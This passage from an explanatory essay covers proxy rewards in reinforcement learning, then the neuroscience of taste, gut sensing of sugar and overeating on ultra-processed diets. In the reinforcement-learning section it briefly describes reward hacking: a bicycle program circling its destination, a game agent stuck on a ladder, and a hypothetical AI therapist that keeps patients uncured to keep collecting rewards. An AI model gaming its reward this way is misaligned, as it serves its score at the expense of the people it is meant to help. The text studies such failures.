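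In the first experiment, an agent lived on a 6-by-6 grid with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box held food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it in the single step when the box was half open. At each step, an open box had a 10% chance of closing, and it then held food again. Fitness was the number of meals. The agent lived either for 10,000 steps with food throughout or for 20,000 steps with food only in the second half. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent had just eaten and on the state of the boxes.

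| Situation | Food throughout: best reward | Food throughout: best fitness-based | Food in second half: best reward | Food in second half: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
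| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both conditions, the best reward function led to more meals than the best fitness-based one. It rewarded a hungry agent more for opening a box than for anything else, although opening a box adds nothing to fitness. This helped most when food appeared only in the second half of the agent's life, because the agent spent the first half practising finding and opening the boxes. The fitness-based reward was the same whatever the agent did during those first 10,000 steps, so it gave the agent no reason to practise.

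The best reward function also made a meal worth more when both boxes were open, although every meal counted equally towards fitness. The agent learned to run back and forth between the boxes, which brought more food than waiting at one. With the fitness-based reward, it mostly stayed near one box until that box closed.

Even the fitness-based reward worked far better with a small penalty for being hungry. The agent begins by expecting almost no reward from any action. With the penalty, it comes to rate each action that brings no food slightly below those it has not tried, so it tries those next. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open more of the time than the winner's agent did, but they missed meals because they did not stop to eat.

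In the second experiment, the agent looked for worms on a grid of 3 by 3 squares, divided into three dead-end corridors. One worm lay at the end of a corridor, and the agent could detect it only by standing on it. Once the agent had eaten it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The reward was

reward = (weight on eating × 1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + weight on novelty × (1 − 1/c)

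where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The novelty term is 0 for an action that the agent has just taken there, and close to 1 for one it has not taken there for a long time.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
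| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

The best agent ate a worm about every 24 steps, while the agent rewarded only for eating usually starved after eating one. The second agent planned with a faulty model of its surroundings, which took no account of the corridors it had already checked and so predicted food wherever it had found food before. It kept planning to eat there and never searched the other corridors properly. The best agent had the same faulty model, but its reward favoured novelty, so it went elsewhere. Learning could not correct its forecast error, but an apparently misplaced value made up for it.

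The substitute goal works only while the surroundings keep their pattern. Suppose each new worm appeared exactly where the last one had been. The faulty model would then be right, and an agent that cared only about eating could stay in one place and feed. The novelty-seeking agent would keep leaving, because eating repeatedly in the same place would bring it only 0.147 per step, while an action it had not taken for 100 steps would bring roughly 0.98. Judged by fitness, it would be making a value error with the same weights that had served it best before.

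The two experiments show that a substitute goal can beat the real one by a wide margin, but they don't show how often it does. Singh and colleagues chose the rate at which boxes closed so that running between them would be worthwhile, and they gave the foraging agent a novelty reward because they expected it to help. Their more general explanation is that a substitute helps an agent that has too little time or information, or too poor a model, to pursue fitness directly. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom they quote, argue that an agent that fully understood the world would do better to care only about maximising its number of descendants than to care about eating and sex as well.

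Real animals seem to value some things that are only distantly connected with fitness. Rhesus monkeys will work for hours at mechanical puzzles for no reward, and rats will cross an electrified grid to explore a new place. Singh and colleagues conclude that natural selection built in the motive to explore, and that animals don't learn it from finding food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to connect exploring with food. A learned reward also loses its appeal if the thing it predicts stops following it, whereas exploring stays attractive.

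### When a means becomes an end

Novelty and open boxes were useful to these agents only as means to food. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly things can go when an agent values a means as an end. They distinguish the reward r(s), how good state s is for its own sake, from the state's long-run value V(s). Value is again the total future reward if the agent acts optimally, but each reward is now measured relative to the agent's long-run average. Climbing a tree may be unpleasant in itself but have a high value because there is fruit at the top.

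A proxy reward r̂ *conflates* reward and value if, apart from a change of scale or the addition of a constant, it is a mixture of the two:

r̂(s) = (1 − β) r(s) + β V(s)

The mixing parameter β is greater than 0 and at most 1. A proxy with β = 0.05 is 95% true reward and 5% value.

The example has three states, which we can picture as an ape being on the ground, up a fruit tree, or eating the fruit. On the ground, the reward is 0, and at each step the ape has a small probability ε (epsilon) of finding a tree in fruit and climbing it. Being up the tree has a reward of −1. From there the ape can stay put or move on to the fruit, which has a large reward M. After eating, it returns to the ground and must wait for another tree.

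Let ε be 0.01 and M be 103. A full round takes 102 steps on average: 100 on the ground, one up the tree and one eating. The total reward is 103 − 1 = 102, so the ape averages 1 per step. No strategy does better. The worst strategy is to climb a tree and stay there forever, which averages −1.

If we set the value of being on the ground at 0, the value of eating is 103 minus the average reward of 1 for that step, or 102. The value of being up the tree is 102 − 1 − 1 = 100, because the ape first spends a step there with a reward of −1, and we again subtract the average of 1.

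| State | True reward | Long-run value | Proxy with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the ground | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Up the tree | −1 | 100 | 4.05 |
| Eating fruit | 103 | 102 | 102.95 |

An ape that follows the proxy will stay up the tree, which is the worst strategy available by the true reward, even though the two rewards look close. Fruit still has by far the highest proxy reward, and the tree's reward is only about 5 points higher than its true value. But under the proxy, the ape gets 4.05 at every step it stays up the tree, while a full round would bring it 4.05 + 102.95 = 107 over 102 steps, or about 1.05 per step.

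The proof that slight mixing can be disastrous generalises this comparison. When ε is small, the value of being up the tree is close to M, because the fruit is only one move away. Staying there therefore brings a proxy reward of about βM − 1 per step. A full round brings M only once in about 1/ε steps, which is roughly εM per step. Staying is better if

βM − 1 > εM, or roughly β > ε + 1/M

Marklund and colleagues prove that this holds however small β is, provided ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². These limits are stricter than necessary. For β = 0.05 they require M to exceed 3,600, but the ape goes wrong with M at only 103.

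Slight mixing is disastrous only in some environments. In the ape's world, the failure requires a β of at least about 0.02. At 0.01 the tree has a proxy reward of only 0.01, so the ape moves on to the fruit. The theorem shows that any fixed amount of mixing leads to the worst outcome in some environments, but it covers only this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues accept that real reward functions are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value, though they expect similar failures in more complex settings.

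Mixing can arise when a program infers what people want from their choices. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A common method of learning rewards assumes that people compare only the rewards they get within each stretch of behaviour on offer. If people also consider what comes afterwards, the program mistakes value for reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that this mistake can be complete, with β equal to 1. The learned reward equals the value plus a constant if people always compare two single steps from the same starting point, these comparisons link all the states, and there is unlimited data.

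They see the same fault in an earlier experiment in which a program played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward learned from people. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, but the program climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. A therapist helps such patients resist the urge for a minute at first and then for longer. A program rewarded for each short success might never move on to longer ones, because a cured patient would stop coming and the rewards would end.

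### What keeps a substitute safe

Valuing a means helped Singh's agents but hurt the ape, for two reasons. First, Singh and colleagues chose reward functions by the fitness they led to, so a function that left its agent stuck pursuing a means would not have been chosen. Second, Marklund and colleagues assume that the ape finds the best strategy for whatever reward it has, so a substitute reward can't help it learn, and a misleading one can only hurt it.

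The ape in the example fails because of two features of its environment. What is good in itself is hard to get often, and the means to it is easy to repeat or prolong, though it is worse than average in itself. If either feature is missing, an agent can tolerate more mixing. If the ape had a 50% chance of finding a tree in fruit at each step on the ground, then with β at 0.05, staying up the tree would bring 1.6 per step and a full round almost 26, so the ape would keep going. It would take a β of about 0.58 to trap it.

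The second feature disappears if the agent gets a bonus for reaching the means but not for staying there. An ape that enjoyed only arriving in a tree would have to eat the fruit and return to the ground before it could enjoy arriving again. Singh's boxes had a similar safeguard, because a box stayed half open for only one step and had to close before the agent could open it again.

A safer kind of bonus rewards progress and takes the reward back when progress is lost. The computer scientist Andrew Ng and his colleagues worked out this method, *potential-based shaping*, in 1999. The designer gives each state a number Φ (phi), and for each move from a state s to a state s′ adds

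γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward, where γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ at 1, as when only the long-run average matters, the bonuses around any loop add up to zero. If Φ equals the values in the ape's world, the ape gains 100 by climbing, gains 2 by moving on to the fruit and loses 102 by returning to the ground. Staying up the tree adds nothing, so the best strategy is the same as before.

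An early program for riding a simulated bicycle got a reward for moving closer to its destination but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to circle the destination without ever arriving. This is a case of *reward hacking*, in which a program raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

Potential-based shaping is safe because it leaves the best strategy unchanged. For the same reason, it can help an agent learn that strategy faster but can't make up for a lasting weakness. Even the best plan that Singh's foraging agent could produce with its faulty model left it hungry. Only a reward that permanently changed its behaviour could keep it searching, but such a reward can also mislead the agent if its surroundings change.

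Another safe substitute is to reward each action by its *advantage*, which is how much worse it is in the long run than the best action available. The best action has an advantage of 0 and all others have negative advantages, so the agent can't gain by lingering. In the ape's world, staying up the tree for a step has an advantage of −2. But the method needs exact advantages. Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Bradley Knox and others in which agents did poorly when the learned rewards only approximated the advantages.

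The pleasure of sweetness has neither of these safeguards. It comes with every mouthful and isn't reversed if the body has no use for the energy. Our ancestors could still rely on it, probably because honey and ripe fruit ran out and because food becomes less pleasant as the stomach fills. Cheap sugar removes the first limit, leaving only fullness to curb how much we eat.

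## How the liking for food is formed and corrected

The brain values a sweet taste immediately, but it can lower that value depending on the effects of digestion, which take minutes or hours to appear. This later assessment corrects some errors within a few meals, but others persist because it responds to nutrients and not to long-term health.

### Tastes that need no learning

Newborns suck and lick their lips when they taste something sweet, and gape or grimace at something bitter. They have had no chance to learn that ripe fruit is sweet or that many poisons are bitter. Berthoud, Morrison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning of food preferences*, count these two reactions among the few inborn biases of omnivores such as rats and humans. Omnivores have to learn almost everything else about what is worth eating.

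The typical facial response to sweetness requires little of the brain. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* describes it in babies born without most of their forebrain, and in rats whose forebrain researchers had disconnected from the brainstem. The review concludes that the forebrain is not the only region involved in experiencing pleasure. The face may also react without any experience of pleasure, so these expressions are an indirect measure of what an animal feels.

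### Liking and wanting

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge uses such expressions to study *liking*, the pleasure we get from something, separately from *wanting*, the motivation to get it. He argues that particular brain systems add the pleasure to a sweet taste, which is not pleasant in itself. If so, it should be possible to change the pleasure without changing the taste.

Opioids, the family of substances that includes morphine and some chemicals the brain makes, have this effect. When researchers injected morphine into a rat's nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, the rat made more of the expressions that go with pleasant tastes. A related drug injected in the same place made rats eat voraciously, especially sweet and fatty food. According to *A Fly's Eye View of Natural and Drug Reward*, liking in mammals depends on small "hot spots" scattered through the brain's emotional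 circuits.

Wanting depends more on dopamine, a chemical that many brain cells use to signal to one another. Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the forebrain. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, yet they still licked their lips as usual when the experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths. They seem to have still liked food that they no longer wanted. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes Berridge and Robinson's view that the wanting systems are "large and robust" and the liking systems "smaller and fragile".

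Wanting can also exceed liking, as when someone craves a drug that no longer gives much pleasure. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating* suggests that the same split helps explain why the sight of tempting food can set off eating even when the food is no more enjoyable than before. A person can therefore overvalue cola either by getting more pleasure from it than its effects on him justify, or by feeling driven to drink it out of proportion to the pleasure.

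### A first estimate that digestion can correct

*“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (Dayan, 2022) offers a reason for animals to have both systems. The problem that keeps animals from learning what raises fitness also arises, on a smaller scale, with food. By the time the gut has detected a food's nutrients, the animal has done many other things that could be responsible. Dayan proposes that liking is an immediate estimate of the food's long-run worth, based on taste, and that later information can cancel it. Signals from digestion then settle how much the animal wants the food. Like Carruthers's theory of valence, this treats pleasure as an estimate that can be wrong.

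The proposal uses potential-based shaping, the method that rewards progress and takes the reward back when progress is lost. At each step, the animal learns from the signal

δ = r + [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + V(s′) − V(s)

where s is the state it has just left and s′ the one it has entered. Here r is the reward from digestion, Φ is the estimate that comes from taste, and V is what the animal has learned from experience about the rewards to follow. It then changes V(s) by a fraction of δ. Bursts of activity in some dopamine cells behave much like δ.

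Suppose a food tastes as if it were worth 8 but has nutrients worth only 2. Before the meal, Φ is 0. The taste raises it to 8, which gives the food a credit of 8. When digestion is complete, Φ returns to 0, which takes the 8 back, and the nutrients bring a reward of 2. The total is

8 − 8 + 2 = 2

so the food's lasting value is 2, however good it tastes. The next table shows how much value the sight of the food acquires if the animal starts from zero and moves its estimates halfway towards the new evidence each time.

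| Meals eaten | No credit for taste | Credit of 8, all taken back | Credit of 8, only 5 taken back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The taste lets the animal learn something about the sight of the food from its first meal. Without it, the animal would learn nothing about the sight until the value of digestion had spread back to it over later meals. The taste also makes the animal overrate the food for several meals, but experience corrects this forecast error. The taste is still worth 8 at every meal, so the animal can go on liking the food as much as ever while wanting it less.

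Dayan simulated three foods. One was very sweet but had no nutrients, and its value rose quickly and then fell to zero. Another was nutritious but not sweet, and its value rose slowly but ended highest. The third was moderately sweet and moderately nutritious, so its taste was an accurate guide to its nutrition, and its value rose quickly and stayed there. Dayan knew of no experiment that had compared three such foods, so these results are predictions.

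### When the correction is weak or late

In the last column of the table, digestion takes back only 5 of the 8, so the food's lasting value is 8 − 5 + 2 = 5. More practice will not lower this value. The animal now predicts its own rewards correctly, but 3 of the 5 are for taste alone. By the standard of nutrition, the forecast error has become a value error. Dayan compares liking to a loan, which does no harm if digestion repays it soon enough. The loan is repaid in full in all his simulations, so they don't show what happens to an animal when it isn't.

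A delay need not matter much if the animal keeps track of what it ate. Dayan tried a taste estimate that faded steadily before digestion had finished. The food's value rose quickly, dipped and then recovered to the correct level, because the fading withdrew the same total credit in smaller amounts.

Delay causes a lasting error in the food's learned value if the animal discounts later rewards and the credit doesn't allow for this. Suppose each step of waiting reduces the weight of a reward by a tenth, and digestion takes ten steps. The 8 from the taste counts in full, but the net loss of 6 after digestion counts for only about a third as much. The food's value settles at about 5.9, although nutrients worth 2 ten steps later should count for only 0.7. Shaping can prevent this by taking back a tenth of the credit at every step of the wait, like interest on the loan. Dayan's model has no discounting,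 so it doesn't need this adjustment.

The animal may also correct its liking for the wrong food. If it eats something else before it has digested the first food, it may lower its liking for the second food instead of the first. Dayan cites experiments in which animals received nutritious and non-nutritious pellets less than two minutes apart and often failed to connect each kind with its effects. People often eat mixed meals, so someone who always has a diet drink with a burger may come to want the drink partly because of the burger's calories.

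### Reward as relief from a deficit

A fixed worth of 2 for the nutrients is too simple, because sugar does more for a starving animal than for a full one. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, build this in. In their model the body has a set point for each thing it regulates, such as glucose or temperature. The animal's *drive*, D, measures how far its present state H is from the set point. If an outcome changes the state by K, then

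reward = D(H) − D(H + K)

so a food is rewarding to the extent that it reduces the drive. Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal which discounts the future and collects as much of this reward as it can will also keep its body as close to the set point as it can.

Suppose the drive is the square of the deficit, one of the forms the model allows, and each mouthful supplies 2 units. An animal that is 5 units short gets a reward of 25 − 9 = 16 from the first mouthful. It is then 3 units short, and the second mouthful gives a reward of 9 − 1 = 8. The third takes it from 1 unit short to 1 unit over and gives no reward. An animal that started at its set point would get a reward of −4 from its first mouthful, so eating would be unpleasant.

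The animal can't wait for digestion to find out how much a mouthful supplies, so Keramati and Gutkin suggest that it estimates K from the taste. Saccharin, a sweetener without calories, makes the estimate too high. If it tastes like 2 units but supplies none, a hungry animal gets a reward of 16 from the first mouthful and 16 again from the next, because its deficit is still 5. The animal has wrongly forecast what the mouthful will do. The proof that reward-seeking keeps the body stable no longer applies, because it holds only if taste is right on average.

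Keramati and Gutkin represent overeating differently, by adding a bonus to the reward for very tasty food regardless of the body's state. With a bonus of 5, the third mouthful in the example becomes worth taking, and the animal goes past its set point even though it knows exactly what the food supplies. This is a value error by the standard of the body's balance. In their simulations, agents given such food settled above the set point. But Keramati and Gutkin chose the bonus to represent overeating, so the simulations don't establish that real animals have one.

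The two accounts differ over what counts as the reward. In Dayan's account, nutrients reward the animal, and taste provides an early reward in anticipation of them. In Keramati and Gutkin's account, the reward depends on an estimate of the food's nutrients based on its taste, while digestion changes how hungry the animal is. They allow that experience can revise the estimate.

An experiment supports Keramati and Gutkin. Thirsty animals readily learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach, though both routes satisfied their thirst equally well. Keramati and Gutkin add that food injected into a vein is not rewarding, and that the same is sometimes true of food put into the stomach. If nutrients could never reward an animal without being tasted, digestion could not play the role Dayan gives it.

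### What the gut detects

de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) studied mice that lacked a protein needed to taste sweetness. The mice still came to prefer sugar solution, and drinking it released dopamine in the ventral striatum, a part of the brain that also responds to tasty food. Scientific American's *Sensing Sweets Without Taste* reports that the preference appeared within about ten minutes. The same mice never came to prefer sucralose, although mice with a normal sense of taste did. The sweet-blind mice must have learned to prefer sugar from its effects after they swallowed it.

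*Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* identifies some of the brain cells involved. After training with sugar on one side and sucralose on the other, two groups of sweet-blind mice showed preferences of 70% and 79% for the sugar side. When the researchers had destroyed one type of cell in the hypothalamus, the mice showed no preference (50%).

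Taste still speeds up learning, as Dayan's account predicts. *Parallels and Overlap*, a review of dopamine and bodily need, notes that sweet-blind mice will learn to press a lever for sugar, but more slowly than other mice. Dayan also cites evidence that sugar and sucralose get the same initial credit. In one experiment, both released equal amounts of dopamine in the ventral striatum, but only sugar also affected the dorsal striatum. Another group traced the effects of sugar after swallowing to a different set of dopamine cells, so it is not yet clear which pathway carries the correction.

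According to *Sweet Taste Is Complex*, mice that can taste sweetness came to prefer sugar within 48 hours when given a choice between it and an equally sweet solution without calories. Silencing the nerve cells that carry the gut's signal to the brain prevented this preference from forming, but the mice were as attracted to sweetness as before. The initial judgement based on taste and its later correction therefore depend on different circuits, so an animal can lose the correction alone.

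The same thing happens with fat. In *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*, mice at first drank more of a sweetener than of a fat emulsion, but within 48 hours they drank almost only the fat. They also switched to fat when the alternative was sugar with equal calories, so the gut's influence on preference does not depend on calories alone.

In *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022) traced the signal to neuropod cells in the lining of the first part of the small intestine. These cells connect to the vagus nerve, which runs from the gut to the brainstem. Of 26 cells that responded to glucose or the sweetener sucralose, 14 responded only to glucose, 4 only to sucralose and 8 to both. When the researchers switched the cells off with light, the vagus nerve stopped responding to both sugar and sweetener.

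Sugar enters these cells through a transporter, a protein that carries it across the cell's surface, and makes them release the chemical glutamate. Sucralose acts on a sweet-taste receptor and triggers a different chemical signal. A drug that blocked the transporter stopped the nerve's response to sugar but not to sucralose, and one that blocked the receptor did the reverse. Mice needed the glutamate signal to prefer sugar over sweetener. The gut can therefore distinguish two substances that activate the same receptor on the tongue.

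The gut's signals also don't always match the energy a molecule supplies. Buchanan and colleagues found that a molecule that cells take up like glucose but cannot burn for energy set off the glutamate signal too. Fructose, by contrast, is sweet and supplies energy, but it produced no response in the vagus nerve, and mice don't learn to prefer it when it goes directly into the intestine.

The liking for a flavour may also depend on whether the body can use the sugar that comes with it. In *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing*, mice much preferred flavours paired with glucose in the stomach to flavours paired with the unusable molecule. They still did after surgery that made food bypass the first part of the small intestine, where Buchanan and colleagues had found their sensor cells. At least some of the signal must therefore arise elsewhere, probably after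 the body has absorbed the glucose.

Most of this evidence comes from mice. Buchanan and colleagues found that intestinal tissue from a single human donor released glutamate in response to sugar but not sucralose. Kowalczyk and Tworowska caution that the animal findings don't show that the same mechanisms determine what children choose to eat.

If people do work in the same way, the gut should help correct the liking for a diet drink sweetened with sucralose, because no sugar arrives. It should not help with cola, which delivers sugar even when the drinker has no use for the energy. Berthoud and colleagues report that hunger affects how strongly nutrients reinforce a flavour, but that animals can learn such preferences even when they are full. They also find good evidence that animals regulate how much salt and protein they eat, but only weak evidence for carbohydrates and almost none for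 fat. The gut can therefore correct a false expectation of energy but still leave the drinker with too strong a desire for energy.

Dayan suggests that even the reward from nutrients may be an estimate built in by evolution, perhaps of something like the animal's life expectancy. The body would then treat sugar in the gut as a sign of better survival, just as it treats sweetness as a sign of sugar. But nothing in the body corrects the estimate of survival in the way the gut corrects the estimate of sugar.

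### Blaming the wrong food

Sickness corrects a liking more directly. In a 1966 experiment, the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water while a light flashed and a clicker sounded at every lick. They then made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks. The rats that had been ill later avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, while those that had been shocked avoided the light and noise but not the flavour. Rats are evidently predisposed to connect illness with what they have tasted.

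That is usually a good guess, but as Dayan notes, an animal may come to dislike a food that had nothing to do with its illness. This learned dislike is also stronger than the learned liking for nourishing food. Nutrients change how much an animal wants a food far more than how much it likes it, although researchers once expected nourishing food to come to taste better.

In Dayan's model, sickness changes Φ, the estimate that comes with the taste. Suppose a harmless food worth 2 now has a Φ of −8 instead of 8. The taste subtracts 8, digestion adds 8 back, and the nutrients add 2. The total is still 2, so an animal that kept eating the food would learn its true worth. But the disgust comes first and stops the animal from eating. Like the fox that gives up digging after too many badgers, it never gets the evidence that would correct its estimate.

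The aversion can also persist after the false belief that caused it is corrected. Someone who learns that a virus, not the chicken salad, made them ill may still find chicken salad too unpleasant to eat. Their facts are now right, but the aversion is a value error if the standard is how well they eat.

### When a false belief adds pleasure

Beliefs about sugar can change how pleasant a drink is, much as beliefs about price do with wine. In *Expectation Modulates Hedonic Experiences and Midbrain Responses to Sweet Flavor*, Mainetto, Westwater and colleagues (2026) tested this with sugar-sweetened and artificially sweetened versions of the same supermarket lemonade. They screened 99 healthy adults and chose 27 who could barely tell the two apart, so that any effect of expectation would not depend on a difference in taste.

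The volunteers lay in a brain scanner and sipped lemonade through a tube. In the main task, they saw a picture before each sip indicating which version of the lemonade was coming. They didn't know that the picture was wrong half the time. After each sip, they rated how pleasant it was. The analysis of brain activity in this task included 23 people.

Participants liked the lemonade made with sweetener more when they thought it contained sugar, and liked the lemonade made with sugar less when they thought it contained sweetener. Neither the type of drink nor the accuracy of their belief made a reliable difference on its own. The reported effect of 14.06 points (standard error 1.74) combines the changes for both drinks, so believing that a drink contained sugar raised its rating by about 7 points on average.

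The scans gave a weaker result. When people received sweetener, part of the midbrain responded more strongly if they expected sugar than if they expected sweetener (Z = 4.46, p = 0.024, corrected for the number of places tested within selected brain regions). The most active point was in the substantia nigra, which contains many dopamine cells. We would expect disappointment at the missing sugar to make the response smaller. Mainetto and colleagues suggest that expecting calories makes a sweet taste more valuable.

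There was no such difference for the sugared drink. In an earlier task, the pictures gave only the odds of each drink. They affected what people thought they were drinking, but expectation didn't change the brain's response to either drink. The 27 volunteers were all young, lean and chosen because they couldn't tell the drinks apart, so the midbrain result needs repeating in a larger and more varied group.

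The ratings could partly reflect what people thought they ought to say about sugar. However, *Domain-General Neural Effects of Associative Learning and Expectations* (2026) also found that learned cues changed how people experienced tastes and pain. The cues' effect on how intense a stimulus seemed was linked to activity in one brain region, and their effect on how pleasant or unpleasant it seemed to activity in another. Expectation may therefore affect perception and valuation by partly different routes.

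A mistake about what is in a food or drink can directly change how much a person values it. A woman who drinks diet lemonade believing it contains sugar enjoys it more, but her general liking for sugar does not change. An observer who saw only her rating and her brain scan might conclude that she values the sweetener highly. He could check this with the information test, by telling her what is in the glass. If she then enjoys the drink less, the extra pleasure came from her belief.

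Digestion might also eventually correct someone misled by the label. This was unlikely to happen to the volunteers, because each sip was less than a millilitre and the task lasted only 25 minutes. If someone drank mislabelled lemonade by the glass for weeks, her gut would have many opportunities to detect that the sugar was missing. On Dayan's account, she should come to want the drink less, even if she still believed the label and enjoyed the taste.

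## What modern food does to eating, and which remedies work

A familiar explanation of overeating is that people evolved to enjoy sugar, salt and fat when these were scarce, and modern food contains so much of them that it is too pleasant to stop eating. If so, overeating is usually a value error, like the cola drinker's. The explanation also implies that people who eat more on a modern diet should like that diet more, and several experiments have measured both how much people eat and how much they like the food.

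### Eating more without liking it more

Most of these experiments use *ultra-processed food*, a category in the Nova system, which sorts foods by how they are made. It covers sweets, mass-produced bread, many breakfast cereals and other industrial products that combine ingredients extracted from food with additives.

*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of 20 adults who stayed in a hospital ward for four weeks. They spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order, and could eat as much or as little as they wanted. The researchers served about twice as much food as each person needed, and matched the meals in the two diets for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and sodium. People ate 508 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, but lost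 0.9 kilograms on the unprocessed diet. Their ratings of how pleasant the meals were differed by only 4.8 points on a 100-point scale (standard error 3.1), which could be chance, and they reported no reliable difference in hunger or fullness.

Later trials found a gap in the same direction. Hamano, Sawada and colleagues (2024), in *Ultra-processed foods cause weight gain and increased energy intake*, fed both kinds of diet to nine Japanese men with overweight or obesity. Hall (2024), in *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*, slides for a talk, gave unpublished interim results for the first 18 people in a follow-up to his earlier trial. Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, reported the UPDATE trial, in which 55 adults in England had all their food delivered.

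| Trial | People | Time on each diet | Extra eaten per day on the ultra-processed diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues | 20, in a hospital ward | 2 weeks | 508 kcal |
| Hamano and colleagues | 9 men | 1 week | 814 kcal |
| Hall, interim results | 18 | 1 week | about 1,000 kcal |
| Dicken and colleagues | 55, at home | 8 weeks | 327 kcal, by their own reports |

The shortest trials found the largest gaps in calorie intake. Length may not be the reason, because the diets also differed from trial to trial, but in the 2019 trial people on the ultra-processed diet ate about 25 kilocalories less each successive day. *When Ultra-Processed Foods are Eaten*, a review, advises caution in using such results to predict long-term weight. The UPDATE figure is also uncertain because changes in the participants' body composition imply a gap of only about 170 kilocalories a day, roughly half of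 what they reported. Both UPDATE diets followed British guidance on healthy eating, and people lost weight on both, but more on the minimally processed one (2.1% of their weight against 1.1%).

Hall's follow-up again found no significant difference in how pleasant the meals were. In UPDATE, people gave the two diets similar ratings overall but rated the flavours of the minimally processed diet lower. Ten people dropped out while on that diet and none while on the other, but taste may not have been the only reason, because participants also rated its delivery and preparation lower.

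These trials show that people can eat much more of a modern diet without finding it noticeably more pleasant, but pleasure may still affect how much they eat. With only 20 people, the 2019 trial could have missed a true difference of ten points in pleasantness. An overall rating is also a poor measure of how pleasure changes during a meal. Two dishes may be equally good at the first mouthful, but one may stay good for longer.

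People liked the two diets equally, even though one made them gain weight and the other made them lose it. If pleasure represents how good food is for the eater, as Carruthers holds, this equal liking could be a sign that it misrepresented the diets. That would be a different error from the one usually described, in which modern food gives too much pleasure.

### Energy density

*Energy density* is the number of kilocalories in a gram of food. In the 2019 trial, the two sets of meals had the same energy density only with drinks included, which the researchers had used to add fibre to the ultra-processed meals. Without drinks, the ultra-processed meals had 1.96 kilocalories per gram and the unprocessed ones 1.06. The comparison without drinks is more useful because drinks do little to make people feel full.

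Hall designed the follow-up to separate energy density from *hyper-palatability*. Researchers call a food hyper-palatable if it combines certain amounts of fat, sugar, starch and salt, regardless of how much people enjoy it. The trial compared four diets with similar amounts of protein, fat, carbohydrate, sugar and fibre.

| Diet | Energy density without drinks | Calories from hyper-palatable food | Eaten per day, compared with the row above |
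|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0.99 kcal/g | 53% | – |
| Ultra-processed, low in both | 1.01 kcal/g | 55% | about 170 kcal more |
| Ultra-processed, energy-dense | 1.90 kcal/g | 56% | about 630 kcal more |
| Ultra-processed, high in both | 1.95 kcal/g | 74% | about 200 kcal more |

Only the 630-kilocalorie difference was statistically significant. Nestle (2024), in *Ultra-processed foods and calories*, interprets the slides differently, taking 630 to be the difference between the second diet and the last. But the three differences add up to the reported total of 1,000 only if each compares neighbouring rows, so the table is probably right. Even if Nestle is right, energy density would account for about 430 kilocalories, more than twice as much as hyper-palatability.

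Overeating of this kind could come from misjudging how much energy a meal will provide. For most of human history, the volume of a meal was probably a fair guide to its energy, and someone who still relies on volume will expect too little energy from a plate of dense food. But *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, a reanalysis of the 2019 data, found that people were sensitive to the calories in energy-rich meals.

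The eater may also make no forecast at all. If a meal ends when the stomach is stretched enough, he stops at the same volume of food however many calories it contains. He may know exactly how many calories he has eaten and still not feel full. His body is then using an unreliable signal to end the meal, but he has not misjudged the food and need not value energy too highly.

### Eating speed

People in the 2019 trial also ate the ultra-processed meals faster, at 48 kilocalories a minute compared with 31 on the unprocessed diet, according to *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* (Forde, Mars and de Graaf, 2020). The men in Japan chewed less per calorie when eating ultra-processed food. Softer food needs less chewing, so more of it can reach the stomach before the eater begins to feel full.

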